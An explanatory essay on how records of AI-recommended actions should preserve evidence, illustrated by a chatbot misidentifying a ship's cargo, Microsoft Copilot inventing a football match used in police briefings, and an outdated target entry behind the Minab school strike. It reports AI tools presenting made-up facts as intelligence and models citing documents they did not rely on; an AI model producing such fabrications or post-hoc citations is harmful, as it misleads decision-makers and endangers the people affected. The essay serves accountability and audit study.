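# What records of AI-recommended actions must keep so that their facts can be checked later

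## What an audit record is, and what it takes to check a fact afterwards

An audit record is what an organisation keeps about one recommendation and the action that followed, so that others can examine both later. Courts and financial auditors relied on such records long before AI. They are harder to keep well when software supplies the recommendation, because the person who signs may never have handled the evidence.

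AI decision support is software that finds, summarises, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of military uses, lists decisions about whom to attack or detain among the possible applications. Some outputs are descriptive, such as the classification of a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Others are prescriptive, such as a statement that the vehicle is, with 85% confidence, an enemy tank that poses a threat, and that the best course is to strike it with long-range artillery. In a milder example from recruitment, described by the trade publication TechTarget, software interviews candidates, summarises their answers and scores them before a manager chooses. A prescriptive output combines several kinds of claim in one line, so anyone checking it has to separate them.

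### The parts of a recommendation

In an invented case, a hospital keeps vaccines in a monitored refrigerator. The hospital's AI system advises the pharmacy to destroy batch 4471 because a sensor read 11 °C for six hours and the limit is 8 °C. A pharmacist approves, and the batch goes to the incinerator.

The advice rests on factual premises, claims about the world that must be true for the recommended action to be justified. Two of them are that the refrigerator stood at 11 °C for six hours and that the limit for this product is 8 °C. The sensor reading is only evidence for the first premise, since a faulty sensor can read 11 °C in a refrigerator at 6 °C. The advice also depends on an unstated premise, that batch 4471 was in that refrigerator during those six hours. If a porter had moved the batch the night before, the advice could be wrong even if every stated figure was right.

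Inference is the step from premises to a conclusion, whether a model or a person makes it. In this example, the inference is that six warm hours may have left the vaccine unable to protect anyone. It can be wrong even when all the premises are true, for instance if the vials sat in an insulated box and warmed more slowly than the air around them.

The recommendation also involves a judgement of value or law. The hospital could quarantine the doubtful batch and test it instead of burning it. The choice depends on how it weighs the risk of an unprotected patient against the risk of a shortage, and on what the regulations require, so temperature readings alone can't settle it. Such judgements can be hard to separate from facts. Anyone can look up whether the manufacturer set the limit at 8 °C, but deciding whether a breach obliges the hospital to destroy its stock requires interpreting a rule.

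Authorisation is the act by which someone with the power to do so turns advice into action. Here, it is the pharmacist's approval. An approval can be valid even if the premises it is based on are false.

Older institutions make some of the same distinctions. For formal decisions by US agencies, *5 U.S.C. § 557* requires findings, with reasons, on the material issues of "fact, law, or discretion", and lists the resulting order or sanction separately. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and from judgments (conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions). A "judgment" in this sense is an inference, not a view about value or law. Where an argument depends on an assumption, the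 analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The vaccine advice depends on the assumption that the sensor works, and stating this would have shown the pharmacist what to look at first.

### Supported and true

Someone who checks a premise later has to ask both whether it was true and whether the information the organisation held at the time supported it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test of whether a sentence written by a language model is supported by the source supplied with it, and the test is well suited to checking facts against an audit record. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, one passage in the paper gives George Harrison's date of birth as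 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that passage, even though the listener has to work out his age from the two dates.

The statement must also make sense on its own to a reader who knows when it was made. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. Many sentences in decision records have the same defect. For example, "storage temperature exceeded" can't be checked, but a person could check it against a file if the record said "refrigerator 3 stood at 11 °C from 07:30 to 13:30 on 3 March".

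The "according to" test covers only the passage the system supplied, so it can miss contrary evidence, which is information available at the time that counted against the premise. Suppose a second thermometer in the same refrigerator read 6 °C all morning. The sensor file would still pass the test, even though the hospital held contrary evidence. The ODNI directive requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information. A later checker needs it too, because whether the premise was supported depends on all the evidence available at the time, including the reading nobody cited.

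Truth is a separate matter, which Rashkin and colleagues explicitly leave aside. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that an answer can be wrong even when its citation is correct, because the cited document itself contains a falsehood. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) makes the general point that whether a proposition is true does not depend on the available evidence, so people may later have to revise a judgment that the evidence justified.

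In the vaccine case two facts are enough to produce every combination: what the stored sensor file shows, and whether the sensor was accurate.

| | The refrigerator was at 11 °C | The refrigerator was not at 11 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **The file supports the premise** | The file shows 11 °C. A technician tests the sensor afterwards and finds it accurate. | The file shows 11 °C. The technician finds that the sensor reads five degrees too high, so the true temperature was 6 °C. |
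| **The file does not support the premise** | The file shows 6 °C, and the software took its figure from another refrigerator. The technician finds that the sensor reads five degrees too low, so the true temperature was 11 °C. | The file shows 6 °C, and the software took its figure from another refrigerator. The technician finds the sensor accurate. |

The combinations need different fixes. When the premise was supported but false, the hospital destroyed good vaccine. The software and the pharmacist both did what the evidence warranted, so whoever maintains the sensors has to fix the problem. An unsupported but true premise is easier to overlook. The batch was warm, so destroying it was defensible and nobody has a reason to complain. But the software read the wrong file and may do so again with the next batch, and a reviewer who asks only whether the outcome was right will miss that error.

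Either question can also go unanswered, sometimes even when the other can be answered. If the monitoring system overwrites its readings after thirty days and the investigator arrives on day forty, nobody can say what the file showed. A hospital that keeps the file but scraps the sensor can establish whether the file supported the recorded fact, though it may never learn whether that fact was true. If the file is gone but the supplier had packed a temperature logger in the box, an investigator may learn the true temperature without learning what information the software had.

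*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate verdict for this outcome. The paper covers claims that every action of an AI agent met a stated policy, and an auditor can find such a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. "Supported" is stricter there than in the table above, because it requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action. An auditor who returns "undecidable" must name the missing record. In an example invented for teaching, a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, and a storage migration has destroyed the approval log for the hour in which one such email went out. No surviving record contains an approval, but someone may have given one, so it would be an error to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

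Automated checking can erase the distinction between a contradicted fact and one that can't be verified. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a benchmark of language models as citation checkers, uses a grading instruction that gives a score of 1 if the source supports the facts and 0 if the facts are contradicted, missing or unverifiable. A sensor file that shows 6 °C, which is evidence against the premise, would score 0, and so would a sensor file that no longer exists, which is evidence only of poor record-keeping.

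### Event logs and records of evidence

Most computer systems already keep an event log, an automatic list of what the system did and when. A widely used US security control sets the minimum content. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists this as the event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* gives the same six items for a related publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

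Suppose the hospital's log reads "alert issued 14:02, approved 14:03", with the name of the monitoring system and the pharmacist's account attached. The entry satisfies all six items. But it contains no temperature, no limit and no pointer to the sensor file, so a checker cannot establish whether the hospital's information supported the premise or whether the premise was true. The times show that the pharmacist took less than two minutes, but the log does not show what the pharmacist looked at.

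A record of evidence preserves what the claim was based on. For batch 4471, it would start with a source snapshot, a stored copy of the sensor file as it was at 14:02, because a link to the live readings is useless once the system has overwritten them. TechTarget similarly distinguishes an "audit trail", which shows what happened, when, by whom and with whose approval, from a "decision trail", which also shows the available evidence, the AI's output and what the reviewer saw.

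An approval shows that a person agreed, but not whether that person saw the sensor file or only the software's one-line summary of it. If the pharmacist saw only the summary, they approved the software's claim without checking it against the evidence, which is the "rubber stamp" that the ICRC warns against.

According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, organisations usually keep the raw inputs and the outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to which material, and with what limits. The hospital might hold a year of sensor files in one system and a destruction certificate in another, with nothing to connect them. Brandes also separates the quality of a record from the quality of the decision. If a record is specific enough and describes a wrong decision truthfully, a reviewer can use it to find the mistake. Checking whether a record is true requires outside evidence,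 since a false record of the same form looks identical. Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the record, is also not enough without completeness, meaning that every entry that belongs in it was made.

Timing matters for the same reason. Brandes borrows a rule from US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. Language models can also produce reasons after the fact. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it absorbed in training and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. Up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this kind. That figure comes from 2024 systems, but in general a citation can point to a document that supports the claim without showing that the model relied on it.

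### Who checks, and what they need to see

An organisation's internal investigator wants to find the cause of an incident before it happens again. This requires the widest technical access: to the raw readings, the software's version and settings, the sensor itself, and the staff who were on duty.

An inspector general examines a public body independently of its managers. If the hospital belonged to the state, its inspector general would need much the same material, but directly from the systems that hold it, because a summary by the pharmacy's managers would contain only what they chose to include.

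A court needs a record that has not changed since the decision was made and that ties each finding to its evidence. In formal US agency hearings, the testimony, exhibits and filings form the exclusive record for decision, and the statute, as published on GovInfo, entitles the parties to it on payment of costs. The MSPB, a US board that hears federal employees' appeals, has explained that its decisions must set out findings so that the parties and a reviewing court can determine the factual basis and see whether the board overlooked anything. *Administrative law judge's findings and recommended decision*, a current federal rule in the eCFR, requires findings to include "record references", so that a reader can locate the page of the record that supports each finding.

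The person affected might be the supplier whom the hospital bills for the lost vaccine. The supplier has no use for the hospital's full system logs, and the hospital has good reasons to withhold other people's data. The supplier needs to see the claim against it and the evidence for that claim, in plain terms and early enough to respond. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, as Brandes notes. The hospital could give the supplier such an explanation, saying that a temperature breach was decisive, without handing over the file that shows the breach.

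The public usually sees the least, because published records must leave out personal data and often much else. Large numbers of these records can reveal a pattern, but they rarely let a reader check a single premise. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to submit their reasons for restricting content or accounts to a public database, without personal data. Brandes drew 25 of these statements from 25 platforms and found that 18, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. A reader of those 18 entries can learn that a platform imposed a restriction and what ground it stated, but has no description of the post or account to check that ground against.

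## Invented facts in two intelligence reports

In October 2025 a British police force gave a safety panel a report that mentioned a football match that never took place. The following spring, according to CNN, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report had misidentified its cargo. In both cases an AI tool supplied the false fact, and decision-makers received it in a document that looked like ordinary intelligence.

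### The Chinese cargo ship

CNN published the ship story on 18 September 2026, and other outlets relayed it. The account rests entirely on unnamed sources, of whom The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) counts four. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that all four described the move to intercept the vessel and two described the preparations to board it. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, answered CNN's request for comment.

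That intelligence concerned the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts that an analyst for special operations command, not necessarily in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) held by the government, and its answer identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

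The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The United States was then at war with Iran over its nuclear ambitions, so a report of nuclear components aboard a ship in the Middle East would have seemed plausible and urgent.

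Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had prepared it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

The public account lacks several facts that an investigator would want. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The published accounts also don't explain why officials rechecked the report or what they compared it with. They most likely used the original reporting on the manifest, which the government still held. If so, the check worked because the source had survived and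 somebody with the authority to stop the operation opened it in time.

Nobody outside the government can repeat that check, because the manifest, the chat transcript and the report are not public. Readers have to take the sources' word that the report was false. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the CNN story, notes that one of the sources also said this was not the only such error in the intelligence agencies since the tools began to spread there. That claim is even harder to assess, because the source gave no number and no second example.

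### A match that nobody played

The British case left many more records. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened its safety advisory group, a panel that advises on the conditions for holding an event, and West Midlands Police briefed the panel on the risks. On 16 October the panel advised Aston Villa not to give tickets to the visiting supporters.

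The police had at first planned for away fans to attend. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, the House of Commons committee that oversees policing, the police changed their minds because of their assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. The panel received several versions of that assessment. Officers briefed it orally on 7 and 16 October. The gold commander, who had overall charge of the operation, wrote to its chair on 10 October, and the silver commander, who drew up the plans, wrote a longer report for a meeting on 24 October.

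Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined these briefings at the home secretary's request. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. One was the claim that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. A member of the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for output that a model makes up and presents as fact.

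Cooke's team watched the recordings of both oral briefings and found that the further inaccuracies, including the invented match, first appeared in the later report. The panel therefore chose the ban on 16 October without having heard of a West Ham fixture. Its chair then said that the panel would rely on the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in force. The match was therefore part of the evidence for keeping the ban, although news coverage has often presented it as a reason for imposing it. Cooke adds that the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

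The panel may have received other AI-generated material earlier. On 9 October its chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied by letter the next day, telling the panel that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. According to the Home Affairs Committee, an AI search produced some of the letter's questionable information about Amsterdam. The committee based its findings about Copilot partly on confidential evidence, so readers of the public documents cannot tell, for every claim in the letter, whether it came from AI.

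People also made errors in the report of 24 October. It blamed Maccabi fans for throwing innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter went into a canal, and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The report described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but an official Dutch report recorded one alleged assault on one driver. It also described injuries to several police officers, but the Dutch police knew of only one, an officer with hearing loss. West Midlands Police had reviewed official Dutch reports during its planning. Cooke attributed the slant to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and found nothing to suggest that antisemitism played a part.

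### What Parliament heard about the claim's origin

Any list of past fixtures shows that the match did not take place. Finding out where the claim came from took much longer, and Parliament received two wrong answers before the source was found.

On 1 December 2025 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police, appeared before the Home Affairs Committee. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quotes him as conceding that the West Ham claim was completely wrong and saying, "I am told that is a result of some social media scraping". Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, asked whether the force had run an AI search and put the answer into the document, and Guildford denied it.

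Guildford returned on 6 January 2026 with a different explanation. "We do not use AI," he told the MPs, according to the news site JOE. He said officers had looked for earlier matches in a police database of football intelligence, found nothing relevant and "basically Googled" the last time Maccabi played in the country. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether this meant Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

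Six days later he wrote to the committee to correct the record, explaining that the false match had come from Copilot. He offered a "profound apology", Radio Royal reported. According to a further letter, evidently also from Guildford and published by UK Parliament, the force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September 2025 to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander received the results by email the same day, and Guildford learned of this on 9 January 2026.

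According to the same letter, the force's football officer had also run a Google search, which explains how the Google story could have seemed credible. Two people had searched for the same fact with different tools, and when Parliament asked, the force named the wrong search. A note beside the sentence in the report, giving the tool, the date and the person who used it, would have quickly shown which search the sentence came from.

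In both December and January, Guildford repeated what colleagues had told him and produced no document. Yet the email of 5 September was almost three months old by the first hearing. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he spoke on 6 January, and concluded that he had not misled it intentionally. But it also found that people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by that date, and it criticised his "lack of professional curiosity" in not looking into the evidence after the MPs' question in December.

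The search was also unauthorised. In the Commons statement carried in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the committee's chair said that the force was still considering whether to adopt AI at the time, and that nobody had checked the information against other sources. A force that believes it does not use AI has no reason to ask its staff to save prompts and answers, and its chief officer can in good faith deny that it was used.

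Misconduct proceedings may establish more. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the watchdog for the police in England and Wales, announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings (IOPC, 2026). The IOPC has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence but has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The suspension makes another invented match less likely, but it does not help readers of later reports tell where a sentence came from.

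### Which records existed

Investigators could reconstruct some parts of the Birmingham case almost exactly and others hardly at all, depending on what people had recorded at the time.

| Event | What people recorded | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot search, 5 September | An email to the silver commander with the results | The false match reached a commander about six weeks before the ban |
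| Online meeting with the Dutch police, 1 October | Handwritten notes, which the officer turned into an email and then threw away | That the meeting took place, but not exactly what the Dutch police told the force |
| Panel meetings, 7 and 16 October | Recordings | What the police told the panel before it chose the ban |
| Written advice, 10 and 24 October | The letter and the report themselves | Which inaccurate claims the force put in writing, and when |

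The missing notes matter most for the number of Dutch police officers on duty in Amsterdam. The report of 24 October put it at 5,000. According to Cooke, the force's own records of its briefing by the Dutch commanders put it at about 2,000. Those commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford told MPs that the report's figure was a "professional assumption".

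An investigator can answer one of the two questions from the previous section here. The figure of 5,000 was false, if the Dutch commanders are right about their own deployment, and the force's record of the briefing did not support it. But nobody can now establish whether the officer at the meeting misheard a remark about Paris, the Dutch commanders spoke unclearly, or somebody in Birmingham supplied the number later. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a recording of the call would probably have shown which was right. The email that the officer wrote from his notes is a poor substitute, because he could have introduced the error while writing it.

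The inspectors found a wider habit of late record-keeping. They received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for several key documents, and found that officers had written the records much later.

In the ship case, the American officials who were about to act could apparently consult the underlying intelligence, and did so while they could still recall the boarding teams. The public cannot consult any of it. In the Birmingham football case, the public eventually obtained most of the relevant documents, but the panel received the report without its sources and did not look for them. The committee found that the panel had failed to challenge the police evidence sufficiently, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

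The Birmingham case also shows why the origin of a false claim matters even after everyone agrees that it is false. If the match came from a careless reading of social media, the force should recheck whatever it took from social media, but if it came from Copilot, the force should recheck everything Copilot supplied, including the claims about Amsterdam. For more than a month after the first hearing, anyone relying on the force's explanation would have rechecked the wrong material.

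### What reformatting removes

The analyst in the ship case used AI twice. The second use, putting findings into a standard format, has attracted less attention than the first. This formatting can remove the visible difference between what a source stated and what a model concluded.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists forty crates of industrial pumps. In an intercepted message, the buyer asks when "the special order" will arrive. A trade website says that uranium enrichment plants use pumps, as do many other factories. An analyst asks a chatbot what the ship is carrying, and it answers that the pumps are probably intended for an enrichment plant.

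No source contains that statement. The model inferred it, and the inference needs at least two more premises: that "the special order" refers to these pumps, and that pumps of this type are suitable for enrichment. An attentive analyst has a fair chance of noticing this while the answer is still in the chat window, because the text is visibly a chatbot's answer, it includes the word "probably", and the analyst can ask where the claim about enrichment comes from.

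Now the analyst asks for the same content as a formal report, and the software returns this sentence: "The vessel is carrying forty crates of pumps for a uranium enrichment plant." The number comes from the manifest and the purpose comes from the model, but the sentence states both with the same confidence. Rashkin and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, would still separate them. "According to the manifest, the vessel is carrying forty crates of pumps" passes, while "according to the manifest, the pumps are for an enrichment plant" fails. But the reader needs the manifest to apply the test, and the sentence gives no sign that the purpose needs more scrutiny than the rest.

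Formatting can also make a report look more reliable than it is. Officials trusted standard intelligence reports because trained people normally produced them by a known process, so the layout was indirect evidence that somebody had done the work. Software can now reproduce the layout without that process. The analyst also loses a chance to notice that nothing in the file mentions enrichment, because writing a report by hand means going through the findings again.

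A report can lose provenance, the chain that connects a claim to its source, even without AI. The police report of 24 October merged information from the Dutch meeting, official Dutch documents and searches with at least one officer's assumption in a single narrative. It also told the panel that more than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military. Cooke describes this claim as a mixture of several sources incorrectly presented as fact. When *The Sunday Times* checked the report's details with the Dutch police, they did not recognise some of them. Cooke found this unsurprising, because only some of the material had come from the Dutch police. Guildford had meanwhile suggested to MPs that Dutch politicians were pressing their police to change the story.

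The report also bypassed the staff whose job was to catch such mistakes. Some of its material had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report. A panel member reading it could not have known this. Like the American report, it looked like finished intelligence but lacked some of the checks a reader would expect.

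Speed makes the problem worse. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said, as quoted in the Hindustan Times account. A chatbot merges five sources in seconds, while an officer doing it by hand needs hours, during which a colleague may ask a question.

### Would the American sourcing rules have caught the ship error?

US intelligence agencies had rules against this kind of blurring long before analysts used chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the *Analytic Standards* document from the previous section, requires analysts to keep underlying information separate from their assumptions and judgments. Its companion, Directive 206, covers sourcing. Both texts date from January 2015.

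Directive 203 sets further standards that are relevant to the ship. Analysts have to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and explain how uncertain their main judgments are and why. They are also expected to consider other explanations that would fit the same evidence.

Directive 206 requires an analytic product to cite sources in endnotes for the significant information its judgments depend on, with enough detail for a reader to identify each source. It also provides for source descriptors, which are short notes on anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access to the facts or its possible bias. A source summary statement can also assess the overall strength of the sourcing and note where it is weak.

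If the analyst had followed these rules honestly, the cargo report would have given the description of the goods in the manifest reporting, with an endnote, and separately presented the claim about nuclear components as a judgment, with a level of confidence and the reasons for it. The analyst would also have had to consider what else goods of that description might be and write down an answer. An officer reading the report would have seen that the alarming part was an interpretation, and could have followed the endnote to the original reporting before any aircraft took off. The analyst would quite likely have found the mistake first, since it is hard to write an endnote for a claim that no source contains.

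Following the rules only in form would have achieved much less. The rules allow a reader to open a source, but a busy commander may not do so. A language model asked for a report in the standard format can also generate the endnotes. These might cite real documents about the right ship that do not identify its cargo as nuclear, and the report would still look properly sourced. The post-rationalised citations that Wallat and colleagues measured carry a related risk, because the model adds a reference to a claim it did not draw from that source. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the cargo report had endnotes.

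The 2015 texts contain no specific rule on AI. The duty to describe one's methods can reasonably be read as covering a chatbot, though this is an interpretation of a general duty. On that reading, the analyst should have told readers that a language model had identified the cargo. That line might have been the most useful in the report, since officials discovered the use of AI only during their late review. According to both Hindustan Times accounts, people familiar with the systems told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, and that there is no single standard for verifying their output.

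It is also uncertain whether the directives applied. They are addressed to the intelligence community, a defined group of agencies that does not include Special Operations Command as such, so the analyst's duties may have depended on separate military rules. Directive 206 also covers only analytic products, in which an analyst interprets information, and not raw reports, which pass on what a source said or a sensor picked up. CNN's account, as relayed, mentions only a standard intelligence report. If the analyst sent out the chatbot's conclusion as a raw report, the endnote rules would not have applied, and other analysts could then have cited it as a source. Their endnotes could have been correct and still led back to the chatbot's mistake.

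## The Minab school strike and the outdated database entry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike depended on the premise that the building was a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. This premise had once been true, unlike the premise in the ship case that the cargo was nuclear. The building used to be part of a Guard compound, and the US target database still listed it as a Guard facility years after it had become a school.

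The head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, ordered an inquiry, but the Pentagon has not published the result. Most of what the public knows about the mistake therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and a few newspapers. The building's history is easier to check because commercial satellite images show it.

Reports of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults.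 But *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an Iranian report, gives 168 as the total, including 123 children. Military Times also reports at least 168 people dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. Either outlets changed "people" to "children" as they repeated the number, or Iranian sources issued two counts. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives 175 dead.

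### A building that changed

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News. Amnesty says the wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, while Newser, summarising The Washington Post's review of the images, says walls separated the school from the base by 2015. Bloomberg found that the walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017. These dates are compatible because a wall that first appears in one satellite image could have gone up at any time since the previous image.

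An image from 2018 is stronger evidence than the walls. It shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025, about two months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. The school also had a website and active social media accounts. By the day of the strike, the premise had been false for at least seven years, and anyone with an internet connection could have found evidence against it.

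A US intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran saw changes at the site and entered a remark about them in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, also a Bloomberg report. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the remark never reached military commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. US personnel reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

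The published accounts paraphrase the remark, but an investigator needs the exact words to judge how strong a warning it was. "New wall and entrance" would be a note about construction, while "this is now a school" would directly contradict the target entry. Even less is public about the later reviews. An investigator would want to know who the reviewers were, which images they used and whether they wrote down a conclusion.

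### MIDB, MARS and the target entry

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" entry. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with layers of oversight, and that the entry might not be looked at again until commanders consider a strike.

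The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. The replacement is years behind schedule, and both systems are in use. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in MIDB. Yet MIDB is still the authoritative source under a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and that Bloomberg reviewed.

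MIDB also supplies the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack, so the right place to correct the mistake was the same database that contained it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to military experts, the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

At least two systems where analysts record remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times. An entry without objections therefore meant only that nobody had recorded an objection in that database, but a planner could easily take it to mean that nobody in US intelligence had doubts about the site.

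Old entries were common. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff began to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical updates took more than a year. Before the war with Iran, analysts refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed ones unverified, according to CNN reporting relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense if the main worry is that targets such as missile launchers have moved, but it works less well for buildings, whose use can change while their coordinates stay the same.

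Reports differ on how the entry classified the building. Bloomberg's sources describe a naval facility. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation said the target list had the building as a factory, possibly because somebody confused it with a nearby arms depot. Checking these two classifications takes different evidence. A wall between the school and the base counts against "part of a naval base" but hardly against "factory", while play markings in the yard count against both.

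### From the database to the first day's targets

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets and was later among the targets recommended for the first day.

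Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders use it to plan and coordinate operations. According to Albergotti, it can suggest possible targets and help staff rank priorities, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Military Times describes a larger role for Claude, in which it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

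Several checks could have caught the error before the strike. CNN's sources said the system staff use to develop targets contained warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed re-verification. Adding a site with such a warning to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Two of the sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

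A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, look at any new imagery and consider disagreements about what the site is. Vetters with access to the 2019 remark would have had to address it. US doctrine makes this step optional, although a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, so an investigator would need to know whether the school site was among them and, if so, what the vetters looked at.

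Albergotti reports that reviewers normally also look over planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a computer comparison of satellite images if anything seems odd. Military experts told him it was unclear whether anyone had requested one for Minab. Reviewers with only old information would have had little reason to request one.

No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials in the inquiry attributed the missing review to these cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have prevented the strike, but the team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets, and the school had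 its own website, so it would not have been hard to find.

### The dispute over AI's part

By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found that Centcom officers created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to The New York Times (2026). On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

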